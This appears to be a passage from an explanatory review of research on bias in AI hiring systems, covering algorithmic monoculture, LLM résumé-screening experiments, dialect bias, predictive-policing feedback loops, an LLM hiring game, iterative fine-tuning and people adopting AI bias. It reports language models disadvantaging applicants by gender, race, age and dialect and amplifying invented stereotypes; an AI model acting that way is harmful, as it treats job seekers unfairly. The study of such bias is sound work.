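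A human baseline is hard to find too. The economists Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. Bommasani and colleagues cite their estimate that 7% of positions discriminated against distinctively Black names. That is lower than 10.6%, but Kline's team made its applicants equally appealing, while the real applicants to pymetrics positions may have differed in ways that matter for the job.

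### Rejection by every employer

An applicant whom one employer rejects can usually try another, but this helps less if both employers use the same vendor, a situation that researchers call algorithmic monoculture. Suppose two employers each reject half of the same 100 applicants. About 25 people get two rejections if the decisions are independent, compared with 50 if both employers use the same classifier. Each employer's selection rate is the same in both cases, and its impact ratios can be too, so the four-fifths rule can't detect the difference.

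Bommasani and colleagues use the term "systemic rejection" for cases where an applicant is rejected from every position they apply to. This happened to 10% of the people who applied to four positions and 4% of those who applied to ten. If each position independently rejected 42% of applicants, the average rate, these shares would be about 3% and 0.02%. The researchers used a more careful baseline based on each position's actual rejection rate, and systemic rejection was still significantly more common than chance for every number of applications.

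Pymetrics stores each applicant's game results and reuses them for any application within the next 330 days, so one poor performance can count against an applicant at several employers. In addition, 42 of its classifiers served positions at more than one company.

Applicants could avoid systemic rejection by applying more widely. Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics run 495 of its models on a random sample of applicants, and each of the 939 people with results got a recommendation from at least 52 models. But nobody applies everywhere, and when the researchers limited each person to models that shared applicants with the ones they had actually faced, people needed 25 applications to bring the risk of systemic rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions had been independent.

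In Kline's experiment, by contrast, the share of fictitious applicants whom every employer ignored was almost exactly what independent decisions would produce. Bommasani and colleagues take this as a sign that excess rejection may be distinctive to centralised screening. But real applicants differ in ability, so even recruiters who decide independently will tend to reject the same weak candidates. Kline's applicants were designed to be equally appealing, which gave recruiters much less to agree on. The excess rejection in the pymetrics data could therefore come from the shared vendor, from real differences between applicants, or from both.

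### Does monoculture exclude more people?

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that the usual objection to monoculture fails. If the number of jobs is fixed, so is the number of people left without one, whatever software employers use. Someone who comes second at one firm may come first at the next, because the first-choice candidate has already taken a job.

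They illustrate this with three candidates and two firms, each of which hires one person. If both firms use the same ranking, candidate C is left without a job in two of the six possible rankings, those that put C last. If each firm has its own ranking, C is left out in 12 of the 36 possible pairs, so the risk is one in three either way. Separate algorithms can even leave out a candidate they all rank highly, since someone who comes second at every firm gets no job if each firm has a different favourite.

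The argument also applies to groups. Using a variety of algorithms offers groups little protection in general, because a group can miss out under many different combinations of rankings, even though one biased algorithm is more likely than 90 that all share the same bias. Whether variety helps depends on how biased the algorithms are. If every available algorithm puts some group at the very bottom, using only one guarantees that this group loses most, while using several may not. If no algorithm is that extreme, a single one can't exclude a whole group, but a mixture still could by chance.

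Hedden and Raghavan find a different objection more convincing. Several algorithms together contain more information than a single algorithm of equal quality, which tends to favour the kinds of candidate it has more information about. Combining the algorithms into one could solve this, though they aren't sure it is practical.

Hedden and Raghavan's reasoning undermines any claim that the 4% figure shows shared screening causing unemployment, but it is a weaker response to the worry about errors. They model who gets hired, while pymetrics decides whose application a person reads, and they think passing that stage has little value for someone who doesn't get the job. But if someone's score is wrong, every employer that uses it repeats the mistake, and the person has no way of knowing. How much this matters depends on how accurate the scores are, which nobody outside the company has measured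 for these positions.

Employers who use language models from different companies could still make the same errors, because the models may have learned similar tendencies. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, tested this with ten open models, each from a different developer, before and after post-training, which includes instruction tuning and preference training. For 76 occupations, they generated vacancies and pairs of realistic career profiles, and asked each model which of the two people to call for an interview. They then changed the name and graduation year on one profile to suggest a Black or white, male or female, and younger (up to 35) or older (45 and over) applicant. They ran each of the eight combinations 20 times, reversing the order of the profiles in half the runs.

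Compared with the same models before post-training, the post-trained models were 3.6% less likely to choose older applicants, and eight of the ten showed this shift. The models also agreed with one another much more. The share of applicants they consistently rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. After post-training, this share ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% depending on the applicant's combination of race, gender and age, with age explaining most of the range.

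Bone and colleagues think the greater agreement comes mainly from skills and education, which the post-trained models judged more accurately. Pretrained models may have rejected fewer people consistently partly because their choices were more erratic, so a low exclusion rate alone doesn't show that a model is fair. The age bias is harder to excuse. In OLMo 3, it appeared during supervised fine-tuning, a form of instruction tuning, but so did the biggest improvement in judging skills, so a developer can't simply skip that stage.

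### Résumé experiments

Most résumé experiments use paired prompts that differ only in a name or pronoun. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) gave seven models 120 real, anonymised résumés with different names or pronouns. In separate prompts, they asked each model how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire them, and what to pay them. The models are old, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 2, because the work began as a 2024 thesis.

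On average across the models, a woman was 14% more likely to get the job than a man with the same résumé. The models also tended to rate women as more qualified. Yet all except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less money on average. The difference was under 3 cents on the dollar overall, and 11 cents in the worst case, Mistral's offers for consulting jobs. Each question was asked separately, so the lower pay can't have been a trade-off for the higher chance of a job.

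A larger experiment with newer models found almost no gender gap in ratings on average. PNAS published it in November 2026 as *Automating inequality?*, according to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026). A team at Bocconi University had registered the plan two years earlier as *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (Elass, 2024). Six models, including GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 American occupations, an average of 60 per model for each occupation. The researchers then had models score the résumés and suggest salaries.

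The near-zero average combined gaps in opposite directions. Antipov (2026) reports in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* that women scored about 2.7% lower than men in occupations where they hold less than a tenth of the jobs, and higher by about the same amount where they hold more than 80%. In a simulated hiring round for the most male-dominated occupations, women were 4.8 percentage points less likely to pass the first screening.

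A cut-off can turn a small difference in scores into a noticeable difference in who passes. If scores follow a bell curve, half the men pass, and women score 0.12 standard deviations lower on average, then women's pass rate is 4.8 points lower than men's. Whether a 4.8-point gap would attract a regulator's attention depends on how selective the employer is. With pass rates of 50% and 45.2%, the impact ratio (women's pass rate divided by men's) is 0.90. With pass rates of 20% and 15.2%, it is 0.76, which is below the four-fifths threshold.

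The Bocconi study also found bias both in the résumés that models wrote and in how they scored résumés. When the models wrote résumés for women, they more often stressed friendliness and a willingness to help colleagues or take on extra duties. After the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, a classifier could still identify the intended gender from the wording 81% of the time. The wording therefore acted as a proxy for gender, much as wording in exam answers can act as a proxy for being a language learner. The models also gave different scores to an identical résumé when only the stated gender changed. More detail about education and experience made the men's and women's résumés more alike but did not remove the bias in scoring.

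Asking the models to be neutral changed very little, but telling them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%. Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, points out in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) that many companies rely on such instructions.

### Why the experiments disagree

Carrasco Farré also thinks the opposite gaps explain why earlier studies contradicted each other, since the average gap depends on which occupations a study includes. Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) found a similar pattern when they generated more than 14,000 CVs for the Mexican labour market and switched only the name and stated gender. Female truck drivers scored higher when presented as men, while male nurses and primary school teachers scored higher when presented as women.

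Occupation probably isn't the whole explanation, because several studies found an advantage for women overall. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported significant bias against men in résumé scoring in *JobFair*. An and colleagues tested leading models on about 361,000 fictitious résumés and found that they favoured women but disadvantaged Black men (VoxDev, *AI in hiring*). A test of gender alone or race alone could miss a penalty specific to Black men.

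A model's bias can also depend on whether it chooses between candidates or rates them individually. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) studies how models choose between candidates. The Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* describes an experiment of this type in which models more often picked the female name from a pair with matched qualifications, but came close to parity when they rated résumés one at a time. A slight preference would produce this pattern. A forced choice between two equal candidates works like a cut-off at 50%, so a tiny preference can decide every case, but the same preference may not change a score on a ten-point scale.

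The results on pay are more consistent. In the Bocconi study, models that knew the applicant's gender suggested 1.6% less for women, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000, and up to $186 less in occupations where the real pay gap is especially large. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026) examined advice to job seekers on how much to ask for. Stating that the user was a man raised the recommended salary by $2,408 on average. When only names indicated gender, all four models tested still recommended more for men, by 0.14 to 0.56 standard deviations.

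When the Bocconi researchers signalled gender through names instead of stating it, five of the six models still suggested less for women in occupations with large pay gaps, but GPT 5.4 suggested more. An employer therefore can't assume that a finding about one model, or one way of signalling gender, will apply to the system it has bought.

### Bias in response to dialect

A model can infer who someone is from their dialect as well as their name. In the best-known study of dialect, *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann and colleagues gave several widely used models the same content in African American English and in Standard American English. According to the summary in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026), models that described African Americans positively when asked directly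 were more likely to give speakers of African American English lower-status jobs, convict them of crimes, and sentence them to death.

Testing a model by asking about its views can miss a bias against a dialect, which is a serious flaw in that kind of test. Removing names from applications wouldn't prevent the bias, because the dialect is in the text that the model has to judge. The models studied are now outdated and the decisions were hypothetical, so the study is better evidence that such a bias can exist unnoticed than of how strong it is in current systems.

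The comparison with people is also limited. According to Marin-Llobet and colleagues, the stereotypes behind the models' judgements were more negative than any that people today willingly express. But people may hide their prejudices, and their survey answers are a different baseline from the verdicts they would reach after reading the same texts.

### Do models amplify human bias?

Marin-Llobet and colleagues go much further than the dialect study. They argue that language models typically exaggerate the biases of both their training data and the people who produced it, and that many of these biases grow with each generation of models. They partly blame preference training, which they say teaches a model to give unbiased answers while leaving the underlying associations in place. Their evidence includes word association tests, which show bias in models that appear unbiased when questioned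 directly. They disclose that one of the three, Lehr, owns shares in a company that works on debiasing.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues make a strong case that models aren't neutral, but their case for amplification rests on studies with quite different baselines. Cheung and colleagues made a sound comparison by giving people and models the same moral dilemmas, but a preference for inaction or for the word "no" isn't a bias against any group. Marin-Llobet and colleagues also cite work on image generators, and Seshadri and colleagues showed that differences between captions and prompts can inflate the apparent amplification in these models.

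The résumé experiments mostly measure how far models depart from equal treatment. That is a good test of discrimination, but it doesn't show whether the models' gaps are larger or smaller than those human recruiters would produce. Where a rough comparison with the labour market is possible, the models' gaps are often smaller. Gerszberg and colleagues note that American women working full-time earned 84 cents for every dollar that men earned, compared with at least 97 cents in the models' offers overall. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the national one includes men and women in different jobs, while the models saw identical résumés. Still, they don't support the idea that models amplify the pay gap. The same study also found a hiring advantage for women, which is even harder to describe as an exaggeration of traditional prejudice.

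The evidence of exaggeration is better for age. Science News' *Biased online images train AI bots to see women as younger* describes a study in which ChatGPT wrote résumés for people with male and female names and made the women 1.6 years younger on average, a difference not found in the real workforce. Stanford's *Researchers uncover AI bias against older working women* (2025) adds that ChatGPT also gave the women less experience, and that older men received higher ratings even when the initial information was the same.

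Finding out whether bias worsens with each generation requires running the same test on successive models. The hiring studies can't be compared this way. Women had a 14% advantage with Gerszberg's old models and almost none on average with the newer ones in the Bocconi study, but one team asked the models for a yes or no and the other for a score. Bone and colleagues found that post-training added a bias against older applicants, which fits the suspicion about alignment, but they compared two stages of the same models rather than successive generations.

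Elsewhere, the direction of change varies between studies. Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite several studies in which biases persisted or grew in later models, including one where models developed preferences between invented groups in a hiring game. But Gupta and Brown found that women's underrepresentation in images of workers shrank between the last two generations of Stable Diffusion they tested. A trend in one kind of bias is therefore weak evidence about another, so an employer replacing a model has to test the old and new ones on the same applications to find out whether bias has increased or decreased.

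## When a system learns from its own decisions

A comparison between two hiring models holds only while neither changes. Many systems keep learning after deployment, and their decisions determine what data they can learn from. A lender finds out whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan, and an employer finds out how well an applicant works only after hiring them. In such a feedback loop, an early mistake can shape the data that would otherwise have corrected it.

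### Police patrols and crime records

Predictive policing is the simplest example. Software uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols, and the patrols then add records from the places they visit. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) analyzed the effects of this loop in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. Their baseline is each district's true share of crime, which they assume patrols should match.

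Their model has one officer and two districts, A and B. An urn holds a red ball for each crime recorded in A and a black ball for each crime recorded in B. Every day, the police draw a ball, send the officer to the matching district and put the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime there, the police add another ball of the same colour. The share of red balls is therefore both the estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that the officer goes to A.

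Suppose crime is equally common in both districts. The correct share is 50%, but the urn doesn't tend towards it. The long-run share of red balls is a random draw from a beta distribution, whose shape depends only on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start. With one ball of each colour, every share is equally likely, which gives a one-in-five chance that one district ends up with more than 90% of the patrols. With 60 red balls and 40 black ones, the final share is usually between 50% and 70%. On average, the loop preserves the old skew without amplifying it, however much data the police collect.

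The outcome changes if A has slightly less crime than B. Suppose the officer discovers a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, so A should get 47.6% of the patrols. If the officer divides the visits evenly, 47.6% of the new records come from A, which is the correct share. But once A gets only 47.6% of the patrols, its share of new records falls to 45.2%, because A now has both fewer visits than B and fewer crimes discovered per visit. Ensign and colleagues prove that B eventually gets all the patrols.

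The drift can be slow, though. On average, when B's records grow by a factor of x, A's grow by a factor of x^(10/11). If each district starts with 100 records, A still gets about 35% of the patrols when B has 100,000 records. The drift is faster if crime rates differ more or the software gradually phases out old records.

A simulation based on Oakland, California, chose where to send police patrols by drawing balls that represented districts. The two districts with the most crime records started with 609 and 379 balls, and each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing every day. Based on estimates of drug use, the first district should have received 56.7% of the patrols. Within 1,000 simulated days, it was receiving nearly all of them.

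### Weighting each record

Ensign and colleagues repair the estimate by correcting for the chance of observing each crime. Suppose that the officer goes to A on 90% of days, and that the discovery rates are still 10% and 11%. Over 1,000 days, the expected results are:

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 900 | 100 |
| Crimes discovered | 90 | 11 |
| Weight of each record | 1/0.9 = 1.11 | 1/0.1 = 10 |
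| Weighted number of crimes | 100 | 110 |

In the raw records, A appears to have eight times as much crime as B, but weighting the records recovers the true ratio. Survey researchers use the same method, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, when they deliberately sample some groups more heavily than others.

Ensign and colleagues applied the correction by dropping records at random. In this example, that means dropping 90% of the records from A and 10% of those from B, which leaves about 9 and 9.9. The ratio is again correct, and the police don't have to change the software, but they lose about four-fifths of their data. In simulations with PredPol, a commercial program that police in Los Angeles used, the uncorrected predictions varied widely between runs. The corrected predictions were still noisy but stayed around the right ratio.

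The correction can't help if the police never visit B, because there are no records to weight. If they visit on 1% of days, each record from B counts as 100 crimes, so a single chance discovery can distort the estimate. Ensign and colleagues also assume that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go. They acknowledge that the correction may fail on real crime data, which are less reliable.

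Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, since they enter the records wherever the officer happens to be. With the same crime rates as before, the formula that Ensign and colleagues derived gives these long-run results without the correction:

| Weight on crimes discovered by patrols | A's share of patrols (correct: 47.6%) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0% |
| 90% | 37.6% |
| 50% | 46.4% |
| 0% | 47.6% |

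Even a modest weight on reported crime prevents the extreme outcome. But the formula assumes that residents report crime at its true rate, regardless of how many police they see. If residents report more crime in heavily patrolled districts, the reports will have some of the same bias.

### Exploration and exploitation

Weighting works only if the police sometimes visit both districts, but if they want good results today, they have little reason to visit the one that looks less promising. Researchers call this the trade-off between exploitation (choosing what has worked so far) and exploration (trying alternatives to learn more about them).

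Too little exploration can create a bias even when groups do not differ. Suppose a manager hires one person from each of four groups, and everyone has a 90% chance of doing well. There is a 34% chance that at least one of the four does badly. A manager who then avoids that person's group will never find out that the poor result was bad luck.

Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022) proposed this as one source of people's false beliefs about groups in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration*. In their later experiment, people playing a hiring game came to assign different groups to different kinds of job, although the groups were equally good at all of them. Afterwards, the players rated some groups as more competent or caring than others.

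### The hiring game with language models

In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave the same game to language models. The model acts as a consultant to the mayor of an invented city and fills 40 vacancies, one at a time. Each vacancy has four applicants, one from each invented group: Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. The model earns a point if the person it chooses does well, and it learns the result before the next vacancy. Every applicant has a 90% chance of doing well in every job, but the model doesn't know this.

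The jobs belong to four classes, according to how much competence and warmth people associate with them. Doctors are high in both, lawyers in competence only, childcare aides in warmth only, and janitors in neither. The stratification index (SI) measures how strongly a player concentrates each group in particular classes:

SI = 2 − average of H over the four groups, where H = −Σ p · log₂(p)

Here p is the share of a group's hires in a given class, and the sum covers all four classes. H is the entropy, which is 2 if the group's hires are spread evenly and 0 if they are all in one class. The index therefore ranges from 0 (no concentration) to 2 (each group confined to one class). For example, a group with 70% of its hires in one class and 10% in each of the others has an entropy of 1.36. If all four groups have this distribution, the index is 0.64.

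Wu and colleagues averaged the index over 30 games for each model and type of prompt, and compared it with results from 200 people.

| Player | Stratification index |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, with written reasoning | 0.89 |
| Average of the frontier models | 1.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, without written reasoning | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

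Random assignment scores above zero because each group gets only about ten jobs, which rarely divide evenly by chance. If each group has one main class and its other hires are spread evenly, an index of 0.84 means about 77% of its hires are in the main class, and 1.39 means about 90%. The models therefore amplified a bias that people showed in the same task.

The bias mostly arose during the game. The models' assignments of groups to jobs varied between games about as much as human assignments varied between players, which would be unlikely if the models simply associated certain names with certain jobs. Claude Sonnet 4 without written reasoning was a partial exception, as its assignments varied less between games.

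Wu and colleagues also checked for existing associations by giving models single vacancies, with no results to learn from. Across 400 such choices, the index ranged from 0.03 to 0.23. They compared these scores with the random baseline of 0.25, but that baseline comes from games with only 40 choices. With 400 random choices, the index would be about 0.02. The highest score, again from Claude without written reasoning, therefore suggests that Claude had some preferences before the game began.

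Existing associations mattered more when the researchers replaced the invented groups with white, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants and used jobs that people stereotypically link to these groups. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash still scored between 1.21 and 1.52, but their assignments varied much less from game to game. In a real hiring system, existing stereotypes could therefore determine which groups benefit from the feedback loop.

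### Newer models

In every model family that Wu and colleagues compared, newer and larger models separated the groups more. Without written reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 scored more than eight times as high as the older Claude 3 Haiku, which did no worse than random assignment. Models that did better on BBQ, a standard question-answering test for social bias, tended to do worse in the hiring game. BBQ's questions are unconnected, so it can't detect a bias that takes several decisions to develop.

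Wu and colleagues suggest that more capable models rely more on past results. A weak model that chooses almost at random treats the groups equally, while a stronger one hires another Tufa as a doctor after one does well in the job. Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite this hiring game as evidence that biases grow in later models, and it supports them on this point. However, all of these models are now outdated, and the trend may not have continued.

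Language models also explore poorly in other settings. In *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, most models did worse than people at Little Alchemy 2, a game in which players combine elements to discover new ones. The exception was OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. Yet o3, a closely related model, had the highest index in the hiring game, possibly because Little Alchemy rewards discovery itself, while the hiring game rewards only successful hires. *Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced* (Guo and Xu, 2025) reports that stereotypes also emerged in another simulated workplace, among language-model agents that started from neutral conditions.

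### Is repeating a success a mistake?

In the main experiment, repeating a choice that works 90% of the time doesn't hurt the employer, because every strategy produces 36 good hires out of 40 on average. But it harms the groups that a player shuts out of the better jobs, and anyone who later relies on the player's false beliefs.

Wu and colleagues tested the objection by lowering everyone's chance of success to 10%. At that rate, a player has good reason to keep trying other groups, and most models did so. Llama 4 Maverick's index was 0.31 with written reasoning, though still 1.23 without it. But only GPT-4o without written reasoning and Claude Sonnet 4 with it scored below random assignment.

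A success rate of 10% for every job is unrealistic too, so the researchers asked GPT-4o what share of the population could succeed in each job. Its estimates ranged from 6% to 87%. With these estimates as the success rates, GPT-4o's index was 0.82 without written reasoning and 0.60 with it, well below its score in the original game but well above random assignment. Frequent success therefore explains only part of the bias.

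Another variant included real differences between the groups. Each group had a 90% success rate in one class of jobs and 85%, 80% and 75% in the others, with a different best group for each class. After 40 vacancies, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash named the best group 26.3% of the time, barely more than the 25% expected from guessing.

This sounds worse than it is, because 40 hires provide little information about such small differences. An employer who tried every group equally often and then named the one with the best record would be right only about a third of the time. Games with 80 vacancies provide stronger evidence. In those games, the same employer would be right about 39% of the time, but the models were right only 26.2% of the time, even though they were told that they had more rounds.

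### What reduced the bias

Most of the obvious remedies did little:

- Written reasoning lowered the index of most frontier models, but often not significantly.
- Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's word choice more random, had a significant effect on only one of the four models tested. It lowered Qwen's index to 0.91, still above the human average.
- The researchers told models to "try to be fair", gave them a system prompt that listed fairness and equality among their values, or said that the city valued diversity. These appeals sometimes helped, but much less than a bonus for variety.
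- Removing the points and changing the task left the index high. It averaged 1.13 when models assigned refugees to Canadian cities and 1.26 when they assigned conscripts to military camps.

Information about individuals helped more. In the refugee task, adding each person's age and education lowered the index by an average of 0.70, while adding hair colour and the shape of a tattoo lowered it by 0.42. Models seem to rely less on group membership when another plausible explanation for the results is available, although Gemini and Claude still scored around 0.7 even when given age and education.

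The most effective remedy was to change what the model was trying to maximise. Besides the point for a good hire, it earned a bonus of

1 / (1 + n)

where n is the number of people from the same group whom it had already hired for that class of jobs. The first Tufa in a class earns a bonus of 1, the second 1/2, and the third 1/3. If a model fills all ten vacancies in each class from a single group, its bonuses for the whole game add up to 11.7 points. If it spreads the vacancies as evenly as possible, they add up to 26.7. With equally good applicants, it expects 36 points from successful hires either way, so variety is clearly the better strategy.

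Almost all the models then scored below both random assignment and people who had the same incentive, but Gemini remained biased. Because the bonus directly rewards what the index measures, the lower scores show that models can spread jobs evenly when rewarded for it, but not that they formed more accurate beliefs about the groups.

The bonus leads to fewer good hires when groups really do differ. In the variant with success rates from 75% to 90%, always choosing the best group gives 36 good hires on average, while rotating evenly gives 33. But with the bonus, rotating earns 59.7 points and always choosing the best group earns only 47.7. When Wu and colleagues tested the bonus in a game where each group suited a different class of jobs, it reduced the number of successful hires. An employer usually doesn't know in advance whether such differences exist. If they come from something like education,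 using that information directly is better than rotating groups or relying on group membership.

The game also gives faster feedback than most employers get, since it can take months to find out whether a new employee performs well. Slower feedback would delay the bias, but each result might have more influence because there would be fewer of them.

### Training on the output of earlier models

A slower loop can connect one model to the next when developers train new models on internet text that earlier models generated. Marin-Llobet and colleagues expect biases to compound through an indirect version of this loop, in which people adopt a model's biases and pass them on through their own decisions.

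Whether biases compound depends partly on how a model reproduces its training data. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) found that a feedback loop is more stable if each model's outputs are about as skewed as its training data, and if people label more of the new examples. Suppose each model widens a gap in its training data by 10%. After five rounds without human data, the gap is 61% wider. If half the training data always comes from people and has the original gap, the gap never grows by more than about 22%.

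In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) tracked bias separately from the loss of quality that repeated training on synthetic text can cause. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, on 27,752 human-written biographies of people in 28 occupations. The model then wrote new biographies, which the researchers used as training data for the next round. In one version of the experiment, the model continued human-written openings, producing about half of the text. In the other, it wrote whole biographies after seeing three human-written examples.

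After each round, the model chose between two occupations for real biographies it hadn't seen. For each occupation, the researchers compared how often it was right about men and about women, then combined the squared differences into a single gap score. They measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. The baseline is the model trained only on human biographies.

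| Training | Gap score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Human biographies only | 13.2 | 42.1% |
| Five rounds, same model continued, half-written biographies | 19.4 | 32.1% |
| Five rounds, same model continued, fully written biographies | 13.5 | 24.6% |
| Five rounds, restarted each time, half-written biographies | 17.9 | 39.1% |
| Five rounds, restarted each time, fully written biographies | 18.9 | 37.3% |

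The gap grew in three of the four versions. In the fourth, it rose to 18.8 after two rounds, then fell as the model's exam score dropped to the level of guessing. A model that has lost most of its ability may have less bias to show. Proskurina and colleagues conclude that restarting from an earlier model makes the bias grow more slowly. This held for the half-written biographies, but with fully written ones, the restarted model ended with the larger gap.

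They also argue that bias grows before quality declines. They cite perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, which improved from 16.1 to 10.6 in the version with the largest final gap. But they measured it on each round's own training data, and text that a model wrote is easier for a similar model to predict. The exam scores are better evidence. In the first round with restarts and half-written biographies, the gap score rose from 13.2 to 17.5 while the exam score didn't change.

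The results are noisy, however, as the gap score sometimes moved by more than 4 points between rounds. Other measures differed in the size and direction of the change. In the version with the largest final gap, the score on one test of gender stereotypes doubled. On another test, the model favoured the stereotyped sentence slightly less often, in 55.6% of cases, down from 57.8%.

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, found much less amplification. They gave models one of seven traits, such as superstitious optimism, flattery or contempt for humanity, then trained each new model on the previous model's output. Another language model rated the trait's strength from 1 to 100. They counted a trait as amplified if its rating in the fourth round or later was at least 15 points higher than in the first model with the trait.

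When researchers restarted from the original model each round and trained it to imitate the previous model's text, traits usually stayed the same or faded. With documents as training data, only 12 of 270 runs showed amplification. Small changes could reverse the result. Superstitious optimism grew in a run that began with 24 training examples but almost disappeared with 26. With more data, traits could last for 20 rounds without growing.

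Preference training was different. Roe and colleagues used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. They treated the latest model's answers as better and the original model's as worse, to imitate users who prefer newer output. Some traits reliably grew when they kept training the same model, in some runs to an extreme level, but this mostly stopped when they restarted training each time.

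The odds formula for preference training suggests why. In the earlier example with a β of 1, one round of training raised the share of answers recommending inaction from 60% to 65%. If each later round starts from the latest model and the penalty applies only to changes from that model, the odds grow by the same factor each time, and the share reaches 80% after five rounds and 92% after ten. If every round restarts from the original model with the same reward gap, the share stays at 65%.

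Roe and colleagues deliberately added the traits they studied, which aren't social biases, whereas Proskurina and colleagues studied associations between gender and occupation that the model already had. The two studies are therefore compatible, but together they make it doubtful that every bias grows with each generation. In Roe's experiments, amplification usually made the text less coherent, which a developer could notice, and one model ended up answering almost entirely in emojis. The gap that Proskurina and colleagues measured after one round had no such visible sign, so a developer would have had to compare the model's accuracy for men and women to find it.

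## When people adopt the system's bias

People can also adopt a system's bias and pass it on. A feedback loop starts when a developer trains a system on slightly biased human judgements and the system exaggerates the bias. Other people see the output and shift their own judgements towards it. If those judgements later become training data, the next system learns from more biased data than the first did.

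*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) describes experiments with 1,401 participants that tested these steps. In the first, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image network on these 5,000 answers, and it classified 65% of 300 new sets as more sad.

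The network amplified the bias because the human answers were noisy, with only 63% of them correct. When Glickman and Sharot used correct labels but flipped enough of them to make 53% "more sad", the network's bias stayed at 3 percentage points. When they used random labels, of which 53% were "more sad", the network answered "more sad" every time, because the features didn't help predict the labels and a cut-off then always selects the more common one.

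Another 50 people first judged 150 sets alone and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. For each of the next 300 sets, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer, and could then change their own. Their first answers drifted from 50.7% "more sad" in the first block of 50 sets to 61.4% in the last. These first answers averaged 56.3% "more sad", a rise of 0.84 standard deviations over their answers alone. People gave them before seeing the network's answers, so they had learned its bias rather than copying it case by case.

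Learning from the network made sense because it was right 66% of the time, slightly more often than the people who had supplied its training data. A person could therefore become more biased by following a slightly more accurate source. The experiment went through the loop only once, so it didn't test whether a second network would amplify the bias further, though that is a reasonable guess.

### Human and AI influence compared

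Glickman and Sharot repeated the experiment with people in place of the network. Fifty people studied the first group's answers and then judged new sets. They answered "more sad" 54.8% of the time, which wasn't significantly more than the first group. A new group of 50 then saw their answers. For two more groups of 50, the researchers swapped the labels, presenting the network as a person or the people as an AI.

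| Source of the answers | What participants were told | Changed their answer after a disagreement | Rise in "more sad" first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 33% | 6.4 points |
| Network | Another person | 17% | 3.9 points |
| People | AI | 32% | 2.5 points |
| People | Another person | 11% | 0.9 points (not significant) |

The label had the larger effect on whether people immediately changed an answer, while the drift in their first answers depended on both the label and the source. The network was more biased than the people it replaced, so the gap between the top and bottom rows doesn't show that an AI is more persuasive than an equally biased person. The second and fourth rows show that a more biased source has more influence even when people believe it is human.

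### Accurate systems and generated images

The same kind of learning can improve people's judgement. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of dots were moving right, with help from three simple algorithms. One was always correct, one was about 25 points too high on average, and one made equally large errors in random directions. People gave their own estimate and decided how much weight to put on the algorithm before they saw its answer.

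Participants' own estimates were 0.6 points too high at the start and 2.7 points too high when they worked with the biased algorithm. With the accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. The randomly wrong algorithm produced no significant bias. In longer follow-ups, each with 50 people and a single algorithm, bias averaged 5.0 points with the biased algorithm, and error fell by 3.6 points with the accurate one. People therefore adopted only a fraction of the algorithm's 25-point bias, but they underestimated its effect. They reported that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although the two had influenced them about equally.

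Glickman and Sharot also tested images from Stable Diffusion, which showed white men in 85% of its pictures of financial managers. In an experiment with 100 participants, people saw six faces, one for each combination of gender and three racial groups, and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the white man 32.4% of the time before seeing the generated images and 38.2% afterwards. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the share went from 28.4% to 27.3%. The question had no correct answer, so the baseline is people's earlier choices. People chose again right after seeing the images, and the researchers don't know how long the effect lasts.

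### Screening applicants with a biased system

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether people correct a hiring system that favours one race. They analysed 1,526 screening decisions, across 16 occupations, by 528 Americans recruited online. For each decision, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were qualified men whose work histories other people had rated as similarly good. Two were white, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. The fifth man was clearly unqualified, and anyone who rejected him had to choose two candidates of one race and one of the other.

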